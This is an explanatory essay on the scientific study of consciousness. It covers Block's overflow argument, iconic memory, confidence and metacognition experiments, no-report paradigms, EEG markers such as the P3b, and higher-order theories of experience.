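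But much of the processing in the cortex is unconscious. Block acknowledges this and looks for persistence that people report experiencing. In an experiment by G. Engel (1970), dots looked three-dimensional only when the brain combined slightly different patterns from the two eyes. The signal from one eye lasted about 80 milliseconds, but people went on seeing depth across gaps of up to 300 milliseconds. The experience itself seems to outlast the signal from either eye, though it persists for much less time than Landman's rectangles.

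### Accessed or merely accessible

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who defend GNWT, replied to Block in 2001 by sorting information in the brain into three sets. Some can never reach the workspace, the system that does the broadcasting. Some is in the workspace now. The rest, including most of Sperling's letters, would get there if the person attended to it.

On their view, people experience only what is in the workspace, and believe they see all the letters because any letter they attend to becomes visible. Block compares this alleged mistake to thinking that a refrigerator's light is always on because it is on whenever you look.

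Block found the sorting useful and restated overflow in its terms. He claims that we experience more than is in the workspace, but allows that the extra letters could enter it. He also argues that being able to enter the workspace cannot be what makes a state conscious, because attention can amplify information that everyone agrees is unconscious. Critics such as Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, think the same data do not undermine the link between experience and accessibility.

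One of Block's arguments against the refrigerator-light explanation is that people say they see the whole grid even when nobody has asked them to report any particular letter. This argument doesn't seem strong, since someone can have a general sense that the letters are available to report without being asked to report any.

An experiment by Geoffrey Loftus and colleagues gives him better evidence. They flashed 12 dots of a five-by-five grid, paused, and flashed another 12, leaving one position empty. People can easily find the empty position if the two flashes look like one grid. In separate trials, participants rated from 1 to 4 how much the flashes looked like a single grid, and these ratings matched their success at finding the gap almost perfectly. So people can judge this aspect of a fleeting experience accurately without being cued where to look. But this doesn't show that they are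 right about experiencing the shape of every letter.

Dehaene and his colleagues also pointed to change blindness, in which people look back and forth between two versions of a photograph and fail to notice a large difference. They took this to show that people see much less than they think. Block replies that someone may see the changing object in both photographs and still fail to compare the two views. Daniel Simons and Ronald Rensink, two of the psychologists who developed these experiments, later agreed that it was wrong to infer from change blindness that visual representations are sparse.

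Separating what is accessed from what is merely accessible made the dispute much clearer, but it did not suggest an experiment. Both sides expect people to report the row the tone indicates and to lose most of the others.

### These letters, or just some letters

From across a street, you can see that a sign has writing on it without making out the words. James Stazicker argued in 2011 that experience may be indeterminate in this way, and that Sperling's observers may have had a similar experience before the tone. They would have experienced a grid of letters generically, without a specific experience of each letter's shape. The brain would have stored the shapes unconsciously, and the tone would have made the experience of one row specific.

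This reply is more damaging than the refrigerator light reply because it doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. "I can see all the letters" is true on either reading, so Block's first step no longer supports his conclusion. He objects that people in Landman's experiment look straight at the rectangles for half a second, and that the rectangles don't look only vaguely rectangular, as they might if they were approaching from far away. He may well be right, but his objection makes the argument depend on introspection again.

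The distinction between generic and specific experience led to an experiment. Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider (2009) put false letters, such as rotated or mirror-reversed ones, into rows that the cue would not pick out. People who expected ordinary letters tended to say they had seen ordinary letters there. If they had a specific experience of each shape, one might expect them to notice that some were wrong. Kouider and colleagues later proposed that people can be partially aware of a stimulus. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* describes partial awareness as a state in which some features are accessible and others are not.

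The result is more probable on the generic view, which predicts it without any added assumption, so it counts somewhat against specific experience of the whole grid. A defender of overflow can still say that people experienced the false letters as they were but could not access what was odd about them, and so reported what they expected.

### A cue that selects or a cue that changes

Block's argument also assumes that the tone selects from an experience people already have. Ian Phillips questioned this in 2011, suggesting that people may experience the top row in detail because the high tone sounded, even though it sounded after the letters had gone. If so, the comparison with an exam fails, because the tone would change what people experience, as if an exam question changed what the student knew about a chapter. Later events do seem to affect how earlier ones look, as in apparent motion,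 which philosophers have interpreted in more than one way.

Claire Sergent and colleagues (2013) tested whether a late cue can have such an effect. They briefly showed a faint striped patch on one side of a screen and then drew attention to that side or the other. Drawing attention to the patch's side, even 400 milliseconds after the patch vanished, made people better at judging its orientation and more likely to say they had seen it. The researchers concluded that attention can trigger conscious perception of something that is already gone.

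If they are right, a tone might do more than select which letters people report. But their patches were so faint that people often missed them, while Sperling's letters were easy to see. A defender of overflow could also say that people experienced the patch all along and that the cue only made the experience accessible. And a cue that works within 400 milliseconds is weak evidence about Landman's experiment, in which the line could appear 1.5 seconds later. To explain that result similarly, a critic would probably have to say that the line revives an unconscious trace, not that it changes how the rectangles looked while they were on screen.

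### How well do people know whether they are right?

Everyone now accepts that a large amount of visual information briefly survives, so measuring its quantity again won't settle whether it is conscious. Several researchers have instead studied confidence, reasoning that people who guess correctly from unconscious information should have little sense of when they are right. If iconic memory is conscious, people should be roughly as good at knowing when their answers are right as they are with working memory.

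Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence tracks whether their answers are right. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same person, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative, and 1 means it separates right from wrong perfectly. For example, someone who can only say "sure" or "unsure", and who is sure of 70% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones, scores 0.65.

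*The quality of perception without attention* (Vandenbroucke, 2013) describes two experiments with this logic. People saw a display of small figures for a quarter of a second, then another display, with a cue marking the figure they had to judge. The timing of the cue determined which kind of memory they could use. Besides iconic and working memory, the researchers tested what they call fragile memory, the longer-lasting store that Landman and Sligte had studied. After each answer, people said whether they were sure, in doubt or guessing. The researchers kept accuracy near 75% in every condition by adding or removing figures, so that a difference in sensitivity would not simply reflect a harder task.

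In the first experiment, people said whether a rectangle had changed orientation. In the second, an arrow always rotated, and they said which way. The table compares metacognitive sensitivity in each condition with that for working memory, where the cue came only after the second display had appeared.

| Memory | When the cue appeared | Detecting a change (24 people analysed) | Judging the rotation (24 people) |
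|---|---|---|---|
| Iconic | 50 milliseconds after the first display vanished | No reliable difference | Lower |
| Fragile | 1 second after the first display vanished | Higher | No reliable difference |

The second experiment is the fairer comparison because people in the first tended to answer "change" when the cue came early and "no change" when it came late, which can distort the measure. The abstract of the published version, *Accurate metacognition for visual sensory memory representations* (2014), reports similar metacognition for sensory memory and working memory, and concludes that our impression of a rich visual world is accurate. The evidence for fragile memory supports this fairly well. For iconic memory, the store that Sperling had studied, the better-controlled comparison counted against it on that measure, though a second measure showed no significant difference.

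Another problem was that the cue directed attention to one figure before people made their judgement, so their good metacognition may have applied only to that figure. The question was whether people are conscious of the uncued figures.

Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, removed the spatial cue. Their study was a registered report, so they fixed their predictions, analyses and interpretations of the possible results before collecting the data. A ring of coloured letters appeared for 250 milliseconds. After a gap of 250 milliseconds in the iconic condition or 8 seconds in the working memory condition, a single letter appeared in the centre. People clicked where it had been in the ring and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Each right answer added a letter to the next ring in that condition and each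 wrong answer removed one, which held accuracy at about 50% in both conditions.

The 101 participants in the analysis could handle slightly more letters after the short gap, as expected, but their metacognitive sensitivity was lower then. The difference in sensitivity was moderate relative to the variation between people (0.47 standard deviations), though in one follow-up analysis it was only about 0.03 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. It was also too large for the two conditions to count as equivalent under the study's test.

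Mixing easy and hard trials can artificially raise scores on this measure. But the number of letters varied more in the iconic condition, so this effect should have favoured iconic memory. When Comay and colleagues used only trials with each person's most common number of letters, the difference was smaller but remained.

They had also predicted that people would be more confident in the iconic condition, which would have supported inflation, the idea that we overestimate how much detail we perceive. The planned analysis found lower confidence instead. In a later analysis that fitted the data better, people were about equally confident in their wrong answers in both conditions, but less confident in their right answers in the iconic condition. This roughly amounts to lower metacognitive sensitivity, and it gives little support to inflation.

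Two doubts remain about the comparison. First, after eight seconds people have had longer to consider what they remember, which might improve their confidence judgements without making the memory more conscious. Comay and colleagues raise this possibility, and answer that Vandenbroucke's second experiment showed a similar pattern without such a long gap. Second, in Sperling's original work, partial report helped when he cued a row but not when he cued a category, such as the digits in a mixed grid. Asking "Where was the letter K?" may therefore be a poor way to draw on iconic memory, and the small difference in capacity is consistent with this.

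### Is confidence just another kind of access?

A defender of overflow can accept all of these results and deny that they count against overflow. To rate your confidence, you use information about what you saw to make and report a judgement, which is access on Block's definition. If experience overflows access, it may also overflow the access used in confidence ratings. Poor metacognition would then show only that people cannot use some of what they experience when they assess their answers.

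Comay and colleagues cite two answers to this reply from the philosopher Matthias Michel. He argues that the same objection would apply to practically every measure of consciousness, and that much of science and ordinary life assumes people can report reliably on their own minds. Comay and colleagues add that supporters of rich experience have themselves favoured metacognitive measures.

The probability you give to overflow before an experiment should be the average of the probabilities you would give it after each possible result, weighted by how likely the results are. So if equal sensitivity would make you think overflow more probable, unequal sensitivity has to make you think it less probable, at least a little. Anyone who counted the 2014 result in favour of overflow therefore can't treat the 2025 result as irrelevant. Someone who always regarded confidence as a form of access can treat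 it as irrelevant, but then they can't count the 2014 result as support for overflow either.

People might also be confident about a stimulus they did not consciously experience. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* considers how people judging the orientation of a faint pattern could be confident in their answers while reporting that they saw nothing. In Comay's experiment, metacognitive sensitivity for iconic memory was lower but still above chance. So even if sensitivity is a good guide to consciousness, people were conscious of some of what they held in iconic memory. The result counts against the claim that iconic memory is as accessible as working memory, but Block did not quite make that claim.

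### A noise that people notice when it stops

Another approach is to look for experience that the person has no access to at all at the time. In *Experiencing without knowing?*, Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) built an experiment around the hum of a refrigerator that you notice only when it switches off, a case similar to Block's drill.

Participants listened to a mixture of sounds, such as barking dogs, bells and a tone. Two-thirds of the trials also included a faint, steady hiss. The other sounds stopped one by one. When only the hiss was left, participants saw the question "Do you hear something?" on a screen. The hiss then stopped, and they said whether they had noticed a change. Finally, they heard two hisses and chose the one that had been playing.

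In about 12% of the trials with a hiss, people denied hearing anything while it was playing but noticed when it stopped. How often this happened varied widely between people, and the researchers analysed the 40 of the 103 people who had at least four usable trials of this kind. The reported odds imply that they chose the correct hiss about 71% of the time in these trials, compared with about 82% when they had heard it throughout. When they noticed neither the hiss nor its end, they were right about 54% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

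Amir and colleagues argue that unconscious processing can't explain the 71%. The hiss was the same whether or not people noticed it stop, so they should have processed it unconsciously to the same degree. In their control experiment, people who heard only the last 30 to 50 milliseconds of a hiss scored 58% or below, so hearing the end of the sound is probably not enough to work out what it was like.

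The argument about unconscious processing is weaker than it looks, because the participants' answers determined how the trials were grouped. The sound was the same, but the brain's response to it could have varied from trial to trial. A stronger unconscious response might make people both more likely to notice the end and better at identifying the hiss. The direct comparison between the two groups was only just significant (*p* = 0.048) and included only the 20 people with enough trials of both kinds.

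Other critics doubt that access was absent. A blogger at SelfAwarePatterns, in a post that shares the paper's title, *Experiencing without knowing?* (2023), pointed out that people had to access a memory of the hiss to say anything about it afterwards. Block could reply that this access came later, as with the drill at noon. But people may also have heard the hiss in real time and not counted it as "something". In the first four trials with a hiss, they missed it and then noticed its end more often than they heard it throughout. After that, they more often heard it throughout. One would expect this if they were learning what the question was about, though they were fairly confident when they said they heard nothing.

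Liad Mudrik, the senior researcher on the study, has since taken a different view of such cases. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) propose that Block's two kinds of consciousness are really two conditions that a state must meet to be conscious: information must have the right structure to be experienced, and other systems must access it. On this proposal, if people really had no access to the hiss while it was playing, they processed it unconsciously. No new result from the hiss experiment prompted the change, and the 71% fits either description. Mudrik and colleagues insist that they are not just redefining a word, and they draw consequences for how researchers should assess theories. But their proposal doesn't change what anyone should expect to observe in this experiment.

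### Experience that nobody could ever access

In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett argued that the search was misguided. They imagined surgeons disconnecting the brain's colour area from everything that uses its information, while leaving the area itself working normally. The patient looks at a red apple and sincerely denies seeing any colour. A theorist who thinks activity in the colour area is enough for experience has to say the patient is experiencing red, but nothing the patient says or does could count for or against this. Cohen and Dennett concluded that such a theory lies outside science.

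A real patient known as G.K. raises the same difficulty. When he was shown objects on both sides, he claimed not to see the one on the left. Yet when that object was a face, a brain area involved in seeing faces responded almost as strongly as when he reported seeing the face. He may have experienced the face without being able to access it, or experience may require something more than that activity. Both explanations predict that he will report no face.

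Block discussed G.K. and answered this sort of objection in 2007, four years before Cohen and Dennett's paper. He agrees that no report could directly reveal an experience a person can't report. But scientists often accept conclusions about things they can't observe because those conclusions are part of the best explanation of everything else. He compares the problem to finding the errors in a measurement when the only way to check for them is to make another measurement. Astronomers who get different figures for the moon's diameter can model the errors in each method, test the models and keep improving them until the predictions fit. Block thinks we could similarly use a good enough theory of experience and the brain to draw conclusions about G.K.

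Block has also said that overflow requires only that people do not access some of their experience, not that they could never access it. The Brains blog post *The Overflow Cup Runneth Over* replies that whatever you are not accessing at a given moment is inaccessible at that moment. That is true in a sense, but Sperling's letters still differ from the disconnected colour area. A tone a moment later can make a letter reportable, while nothing could make the patient's red reportable. Cohen and Dennett's objection therefore applies to a much more extreme claim than the one Block draws from Sperling.

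Block's explanation combines the psychology with the neuroscience. If the brain's machinery for experience does not include its machinery for access, that would explain why the two have different capacities, and he takes this as a reason to believe that they are separate. But a critic can explain the different capacities equally well by saying that unconscious visual storage holds more than working memory. Block's explanation is better only if people experience all the letters in specific detail, which the arguments about generic experience and late cues put in doubt.

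*Methodological issues in consciousness research* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) describes a general form of this problem. Researchers have to translate button presses and brain signals into words such as "experience" and "perception". Rival theorists use those words differently, so their concepts shape how they interpret the evidence.

Block also distinguishes what experience requires from what it consists of. A banana could not grow without light, but light is not one of its ingredients. Similarly, he allows that the brain might never produce experience without access, even if access is not part of experience. This makes his thesis easier to defend but harder to test, since it could be true even if nobody ever finds one without the other.

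Block does suggest one experiment, a brain-scanning version of a study like the one in which the psychologist Anne Treisman and colleagues found a partial-report advantage for moving dots. He expects a motion area called V5 to remain active after the dots disappear, but a critic who believes in unconscious storage could expect the same.

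## Can experiments separate an experience from awareness of it and from the report?

Activity in V5 after the dots vanish would be hard to interpret, for a reason that affects most brain studies of consciousness. Researchers usually show people the same faint stimulus many times, ask after each trial whether they saw it, and compare brain activity on the "seen" and "unseen" trials. Because the stimulus doesn't change, they hope that any difference comes from the experience. But some laboratories found a difference within about 100 milliseconds of the stimulus, while others found none until after 300.

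Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012), in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, explained the conflict with a distinction that Tom de Graaf and two colleagues also drew that year. Researchers want to find the neural correlate of an experience, the smallest set of brain events sufficient for it. But comparing seen and unseen trials also picks up prerequisites, which help determine whether the experience occurs, and consequences, which follow from it. All three can differ between seen and unseen trials, so the comparison does not separate them.

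### Before and after an experience

A prerequisite can even come before the stimulus. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex sometimes makes people see a flash of light. In one experiment that Aru and colleagues describe, people were 15% more likely to see the flash at one phase of the brain's alpha rhythm, which cycles about ten times a second, than at the opposite phase. Nobody experiences the flash before the pulse, so the rhythm's phase before the pulse cannot be part of the experience.

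The consequences of an experience are harder to recognise. Some neurons in the medial temporal lobe fire when a patient recognises a picture and stay silent when the patient does not, so researchers can tell from the firing alone whether the patient saw the picture. But people who have lost this region still see normally from moment to moment, and only fail to form memories of what they saw. Aru and colleagues conclude that the firing belongs to memory. They add that anyone who thinks consciousness has a function should expect such consequences, because whatever experience makes possible will happen more on trials where the person sees the stimulus.

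The same region can appear to play a different role in another experiment. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture, and what people see switches between the two every few seconds. *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception* (2018) describes recordings from patients during rivalry. Neurons in the medial frontal lobe became active about two seconds before a switch, whichever picture was coming. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe that responded to particular pictures became active about one second before the switch. Neither group became active so early when the picture on the screen changed. So medial temporal activity looks like a consequence of seeing in one experiment and a prerequisite in another, and researchers cannot assign each brain area to one of the three groups across all experiments.

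### Taking away the report

Reporting is the easiest consequence to remove. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, adapt Block's comparison with a refrigerator light, likening a request for a report to opening the door. People who have seen a stimulus have to keep it in mind and decide what to say about it. People who have seen nothing have nothing to remember, so researchers can mistake activity from remembering and deciding for activity from seeing.

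Stefan Frässle and colleagues (2014) used eye movements instead of reports to track what people saw. They showed stripes moving left to one eye and stripes moving right to the other, which produces rivalry, where people's perception alternates between the two. *The No-Report Paradigm* explains that the eyes slowly follow whichever motion a person currently sees and then jump back, so the direction of the slow movement shows which stripes they see. After checking that these movements agreed with people's reports, the researchers scanned the brains of people who only watched. They compared rivalry with a replay, in which the display itself changed. According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, rivalry produced more frontal activity than the replay when people reported what they saw, but this difference almost disappeared when they made no reports.

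This is good evidence that the frontal activity does not cause the switches, but weaker evidence about experience, because people also experience switches during the replay. If some frontal activity accompanies every experienced change, subtracting the activity during the replay removes it. Zaretskaya and Narinyan (2014), in *Introspection, attention or awareness?*, note that the temporal areas involved in rivalry vary with what the pictures show, while frontal and parietal activity seems common to all pictures. This pattern would be expected if the frontal and parietal areas register that something has changed, whatever the change is.

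The size of the drop also matters. Naber, one of the original experimenters, and Brascamp describe the frontal signals as strongly diminished in *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?* (2015). Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014), in an article with the same title, warned against discarding relevant evidence while trying to remove prerequisites and consequences. Scanners measure blood oxygen over many thousands of neurons, so they can miss changes where some neurons fire more and their neighbours fire less. Some of the same researchers later recorded from single neurons in monkeys during rivalry without reports. *Neuronal discharges in the prefrontal cortex reflect changes in conscious perception* (2019) describes prefrontal firing that changed with what the animals apparently saw.

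### A brain wave that depends on the task

The P3b is a positive wave that scalp electrodes detect from about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. It had appeared so regularly on trials where people saw the stimulus that supporters of GNWT treated it as a sign of conscious access. Pitts and his colleagues tested this in a three-phase experiment. In the first phase, people did a distracting task while a shape made of short lines appeared in the centre of the display more than 200 times, for 300 milliseconds each time. Afterwards, about half of them said they had not noticed a shape, and many were surprised to have missed it.

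The question itself drew attention to the shape. When people returned to the same task in the second phase, they all noticed the shape, although they still did not need it for anything. In the third phase they had to tell shapes apart. The researchers compared brain waves for the shape with those for randomly arranged lines:

| Phase | Saw the shape? | Needed it for the task? | Waves that distinguished it from random lines |
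|---|---|---|---|
| 1, people who missed it | No | No | An early negative wave, 160–220 milliseconds |
| 2 | Yes | No | The early wave and another negative wave, 200–300 milliseconds |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Both negative waves and several later signals, including the P3b |

People in the second phase saw the shape without producing a P3b. The negative wave at 200–300 milliseconds, called the visual awareness negativity, is therefore a better candidate for the correlate. It also appeared in the first phase among people who noticed the shape unprompted.

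This design has no condition in which people look for a shape and fail to see it. Pitts and colleagues included one by using masking, in which a second image follows the first and can hide it. They showed shapes and coloured lines for either 16 milliseconds, too briefly to see, or 300 milliseconds, and varied whether people had to look for the shapes or the lines. In the 18 people analysed, visible items produced a negative wave at about 200–240 milliseconds whether or not they were relevant to the task. Only visible items that were relevant produced a strong P3b, at about 380–480 milliseconds.

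Critics found two weaknesses in experiments like these. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* (2018) points out that people answered questions about the irrelevant shape only after a block of 600 trials, so they had to generalise from memory about something they had no reason to remember. They may not have seen it on every trial. People may also see a stimulus less vividly when they do not have to report it, and this could be why the P3b disappears. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022) tested this in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts* and found that experience was degraded without reports, but that the degradation did not affect the size of the P3b.

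Studies of touch give similar results. *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity* (2025) describes touches that were always near the limit of what people could feel. When the touches did not matter to the task, the P3b was about the same as when people felt touches passively without reporting them. The paper also cites an experiment by Schröder and colleagues in which people had to match a touch to something they saw, so the absence of a touch mattered as much as its presence. In that experiment, the P3b no longer varied with whether people felt the touch.

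*Two stages of processing for visual awareness* reports a newer experiment that addresses the complaint about memory. People played a video game while faces and objects occasionally appeared in the background. On a third of trials, the game paused half a second after the stimulus appeared, and people were asked whether they had seen something. The researchers used brain signals from these trials to train a computer program to distinguish seen from unseen stimuli, then applied it to the other two-thirds, which had no question. The trials it classed as seen contained the visual awareness negativity and further signals at about 320–550 milliseconds, but no P3b. On the trials with a question, the P3b came only at 800–1,000 milliseconds, after the question had appeared.

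The missing P3b is more informative than the waves that remained. If the program used the visual awareness negativity to classify trials as seen, those trials were bound to contain it. The same problem may apply to the signals at 320–550 milliseconds, although the researchers suggest that these may reflect a second stage necessary for awareness.

Filimonov, Koivisto and Revonsuo (2026), in *New evidence and challenges in ERP and MEG correlates of consciousness*, note that three earlier reviews had accepted the visual awareness negativity as a proper correlate of visual consciousness. Pitts and colleagues were more cautious in 2014, because it might instead reflect attention to an object. They also chose to count a stimulus as consciously perceived only if people could report it, and to call earlier processing "pre-conscious". Someone who believes in overflow could suspect that people in the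 first phase experienced the shape without having access to it. If so, the visual awareness negativity would be a correlate of access, even though the waves would be the same.

### People can think without reporting

Block, in *What is wrong with the no-report paradigm and how to fix it* (2019), argues that no-report experiments are less decisive than they seem, because people who make no report may still be thinking about what they see. Someone who watches two pictures alternate for ten minutes with nothing else to do will probably notice the changes and think about them. Any frontal activity that remains without a report could therefore come from thought. The same problem applies to monkeys, and Block later called it the bored monkey problem.

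His objection protects theories that base consciousness in sensory areas at the back of the brain. Defenders of these theories can say that frontal activity was not necessary for seeing if it disappears when reports stop, and that it reflected the subjects' thinking if it remains. As with the confidence experiments, a defender who gives the second explanation whenever the activity remains cannot claim much support from the experiments in which it disappears.

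Block therefore proposes removing the thinking as well. Jan Brascamp and colleagues (2015) had created a form of rivalry in which the two eyes' patterns were so similar that people could not report the switches between them. Frontal and parietal areas barely responded to these switches. If experience changed with each switch, it changed without the frontal response that many theories require. People could hardly have been thinking about the change either, since they had not noticed it.

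Phillips and Morales (2020), in *The fundamental problem with no-cognition paradigms*, object to this kind of design. One difficulty is that a theorist who ties consciousness to cognition can say that the visual system switched between the patterns while experience stayed the same. Because people can't notice the switch, they don't think about it, but researchers also lose the best evidence that people's experience changed.

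Eye movements have a milder version of this problem. Block describes how researchers calibrate such indicators on people who report what they see, then trust them when nobody is reporting. This assumes that the indicator still follows experience once reports stop. But a reflex might instead follow unconscious visual processing, which may match experience only when people are paying attention to what they see. The assumption is reasonable for vivid rivalry between stripes that move in opposite directions, but much less secure for patterns that people cannot tell apart.

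### Equal accuracy and unequal seeing

Even when an experiment removes reports, theories disagree about whether an experience requires awareness of it. First-order theories allow that someone can consciously see red without representing that they are seeing red, while higher-order theories rule this out. Rosenthal and Weisberg start from the observation that we are not aware of being in our unconscious mental states, and infer that a conscious state is one we are aware of being in. On their theory, this awareness is a further state that represents the first. The further state is almost always unconscious, so people do not normally notice it, and the theory does not require them to introspect.

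Brain scans can test this distinction only if we assume which brain areas the further state depends on. Higher-order theorists usually expect it to depend on prefrontal cortex, while many first-order theorists expect visual areas to be enough for visual experience. But GNWT also gives prefrontal cortex a central role. It is a first-order theory on the definition above, because broadcasting a content does not require representing oneself as being in a state. Evidence that prefrontal cortex is necessary for experience would therefore not show that higher-order theories are true. A higher-order theorist could also hold that the further state depends on other areas.

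Comparing conditions in which people are equally accurate seems to offer a more direct test. People usually identify a stimulus better when they consciously see it, so comparing seen with unseen trials partly means comparing good with poor performance. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham (2006) removed this difference. They flashed a square or a diamond, then a mask that fitted around it. With masks of this kind, accuracy is high when the delay before the mask is very short, drops when it is a little longer, and rises again when it is longer still, so they could choose two delays that gave the same accuracy. At the longer delay, people were more likely to say they had seen the shape and less likely to say they had guessed.

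Earlier comparisons of conscious and unconscious perception had found differences across a large network of frontal and parietal areas. Aru and colleagues report that when accuracy was matched, only one region, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, still differed between the two. A higher-order theorist can explain this neatly by saying that the visual information was equally good at both delays, so the first-order states were too, and people differed only in their awareness of those states.

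The explanation assumes that equal accuracy means equal first-order states, and this is doubtful. Suppose the visual system produces a number on each trial, positive for a square and negative for a diamond, and people answer according to its sign. They say "seen" only when the number is above 2 or below −2. Now consider two conditions in which a square appears:

- In the weak condition, the number averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 1.
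- In the strong condition, the number averages 2 and has a standard deviation of 2.

The average signal is one standard deviation above zero in both the weak and strong conditions, so people are right about 84% of the time in each. But they say "seen" on about 16% of weak trials and 52% of strong ones. This difference comes entirely from the size of the first-order signal, which is both larger and noisier in the strong condition. Matching accuracy equates the ratio of signal to noise, but it doesn't settle whether a stronger signal makes the experience more vivid.

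Other doubts concern the masks, because the two delays produce different displays and people may use different cues to judge them. Ali Jannati and Vincent Di Lollo (2012) argued that people's criteria for saying "seen" explained the difference in reports. If so, the prefrontal activity could reflect how people decided what to say. The experiment still shows that reported seeing can differ when accuracy is the same, but it is weaker evidence for deciding between first-order and higher-order theories than it first appears.

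### A higher-order state with nothing beneath it

If one state represents another, it can presumably misrepresent it. Rosenthal and Weisberg accept that people can be wrong about what they perceive, and say that such errors change what their experience is like. In the most extreme error, someone represents themselves as seeing red but has no first-order visual state of red at all. Is it like anything to be that person?

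Rosenthal answers that it is just like seeing red, because what an experience is like depends on how one's mental life appears to one. Block argued in 2011 that this is disastrous for the theory. Under the theory, a state is conscious when a person represents being in it, but here the person has an experience even though the state they represent does not exist. Weisberg replied in Rosenthal's defense that the conscious state can merely appear to exist, as the object of a hallucination does.

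In Richard Brown's version of the theory, the higher-order representation is itself the experience, so nothing is missing when the first-order state is absent. Self-representational theorists rule this case out because they hold that a conscious state represents both the world and itself, so the two parts cannot occur separately. Rosenthal and Weisberg doubt that this helps much if the link between the parts is only representational, since the theory would then hardly differ from theirs. If the link is a special, noncausal kind of acquaintance, they do not see what evidence from psychology or neuroscience could reveal it.

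Still other theorists think of the higher-order state as a pointer. It only picks out a state in the visual system and marks it as a genuine perception, without containing a picture of red itself. If there is no visual state to point to, the pointer should not produce an experience of red.

This disagreement began with an imaginary case, but the two views predict different things about real brains. If the higher-order state alone determines what an experience is like, it must contain all the detail of the experience. Assuming that higher-order states occur in the prefrontal cortex, someone looking at a garden would need a representation there of each colour and shape they see. On the pointer view, the prefrontal cortex needs only enough information to pick out the right activity in visual areas, and those areas supply the detail.

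The two views also make different predictions about brain damage. If visual areas stopped representing colour while the higher-order state stayed the same, Rosenthal and Brown should expect experience of colour to continue, while a pointer theorist should expect it to stop. Lau and Brown point to rare patients with damage to the primary visual cortex who report vivid visual hallucinations. These cases are suggestive, but other visual areas may survive and supply the content. The argument works only if a patient has lost every first-order representation that could match the hallucination, which is very hard to establish.

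### Does the prefrontal cortex contain the picture?

Researchers can try to work out from prefrontal activity what someone is seeing. Recordings from monkeys show that some prefrontal neurons track what the animal perceives even when it makes no report. Rosenthal and Brown should expect this, but it favours their views only slightly. Prefrontal cortex also helps animals to remember, plan and choose, so a pointer theorist would expect to find some visual content there too. A first-order theorist can reply that a bored monkey with nothing to report may still be thinking about what it sees.

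A failure to find detailed content in the prefrontal cortex would be more informative, if the method was sensitive enough to detect it. Rosenthal and Brown could not then easily explain why people experience a detailed scene when their prefrontal cortex contains only a rough summary. They could say that experience is less detailed than it seems, which would bring them back to the dispute about Sperling's letters, or they could locate the higher-order state outside the prefrontal cortex.

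Elaheh Hatamimajoumerd and colleagues (2022) used masking to make pictures visible or invisible, and scanned people both when they made reports and when they did not. Without reports, the overall frontal response to visible pictures disappeared, which is one of the results Cohen (2024) cites. But the researchers could still tell from the fine pattern of frontal activity whether a picture had been visible. A pointer should carry this information, but one would also expect the same result if people merely noticed that a picture had appeared, so Block's objection applies again.

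Rivalry is a poor way to look for a signal of this kind. The person always sees one picture or the other, so a general mark meaning "this is conscious" might produce the same amount of activity throughout. Comparing visible with invisible pictures should reveal the mark, while comparing two visible pictures should mostly reveal content. Phillips notes in *In defense of a distinction* that Block calls what the first comparison reveals the total neural correlate of an experience, meaning everything that suffices for it, and what the second reveals the core correlate, meaning the part that distinguishes one experience from another. On the pointer view, prefrontal activity could belong to the total correlate of seeing red without belonging to the core correlate.

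Mudrik and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found problems for the most ambitious theories on both sides. Removing reports greatly reduces prefrontal activity but leaves activity in sensory areas largely unaffected, so consciousness probably does not need activity spread across the whole brain. Yet parts of the prefrontal cortex, such as the inferior frontal cortex, stayed linked to visual experience in most of the experiments. Mudrik and colleagues take this to challenge the claim that sensory areas are sufficient for consciousness. That conclusion depends on the assumption that people were not thinking about what they saw.

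They suggest that sensory theories explain what gives an experience its character, while theories such as GNWT and higher-order theory explain how a person gains access to it. This fits the pointer view well, but Rosenthal and Brown think that higher-order states determine the experience's character as well as the person's access to it.

Phillips objects that Mudrik and colleagues make access necessary for consciousness by definition. He says Block's claim that experience can occur without access may be false, but a new definition cannot show that it is. He also thinks they have rediscovered an existing distinction between what makes an experience the one it is and what makes it an experience at all. Even if everyone adopted their terms, people would still need a way to ask Block's question. Phillips seems right, but experimenters may still find the proposal by Mudrik and colleagues useful,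 because following it means comparing theories of content with each other and theories of access with each other.

### When the measure decides the result

All of these experiments need a measure of whether a person was conscious of a stimulus. Irvine (2011), in *Consciousness Science*, argues that researchers have no adequate way of choosing one. Subjective measures rely on what people say about their experience or confidence, while objective measures rely on how well they detect or identify stimuli.

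This problem goes back at least to 1884, when Peirce and Joseph Jastrow studied how well people could detect tiny changes in a weight resting on a finger. People could tell increases from decreases better than chance even when they had no confidence in their answers. Their performance counts as unconscious perception if confidence measures consciousness, but as conscious perception with low confidence if accuracy does.

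Reports also depend on how much evidence people want before they will say something, which psychologists call a response criterion. Irvine gives the example of experiments in the 1940s in which people read briefly flashed words and were worse at reporting swear words than neutral ones. They may have seen both equally well but wanted to be surer before saying a rude word to a psychologist. This explanation is simpler than the one psychologists first proposed, that people perceived the rude words unconsciously and repressed them.

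How to interpret the prefrontal activity in Lau and Passingham's experiment depends on which measure of consciousness is used. By a subjective measure, people were more conscious of the shapes at the longer delay, and the prefrontal activity may explain the difference. By an objective measure, they were equally conscious at both delays because they were equally accurate, so the activity must have come from something else, such as a change in criterion. Further scans wouldn't settle which interpretation is right, because both are consistent with the same scans.

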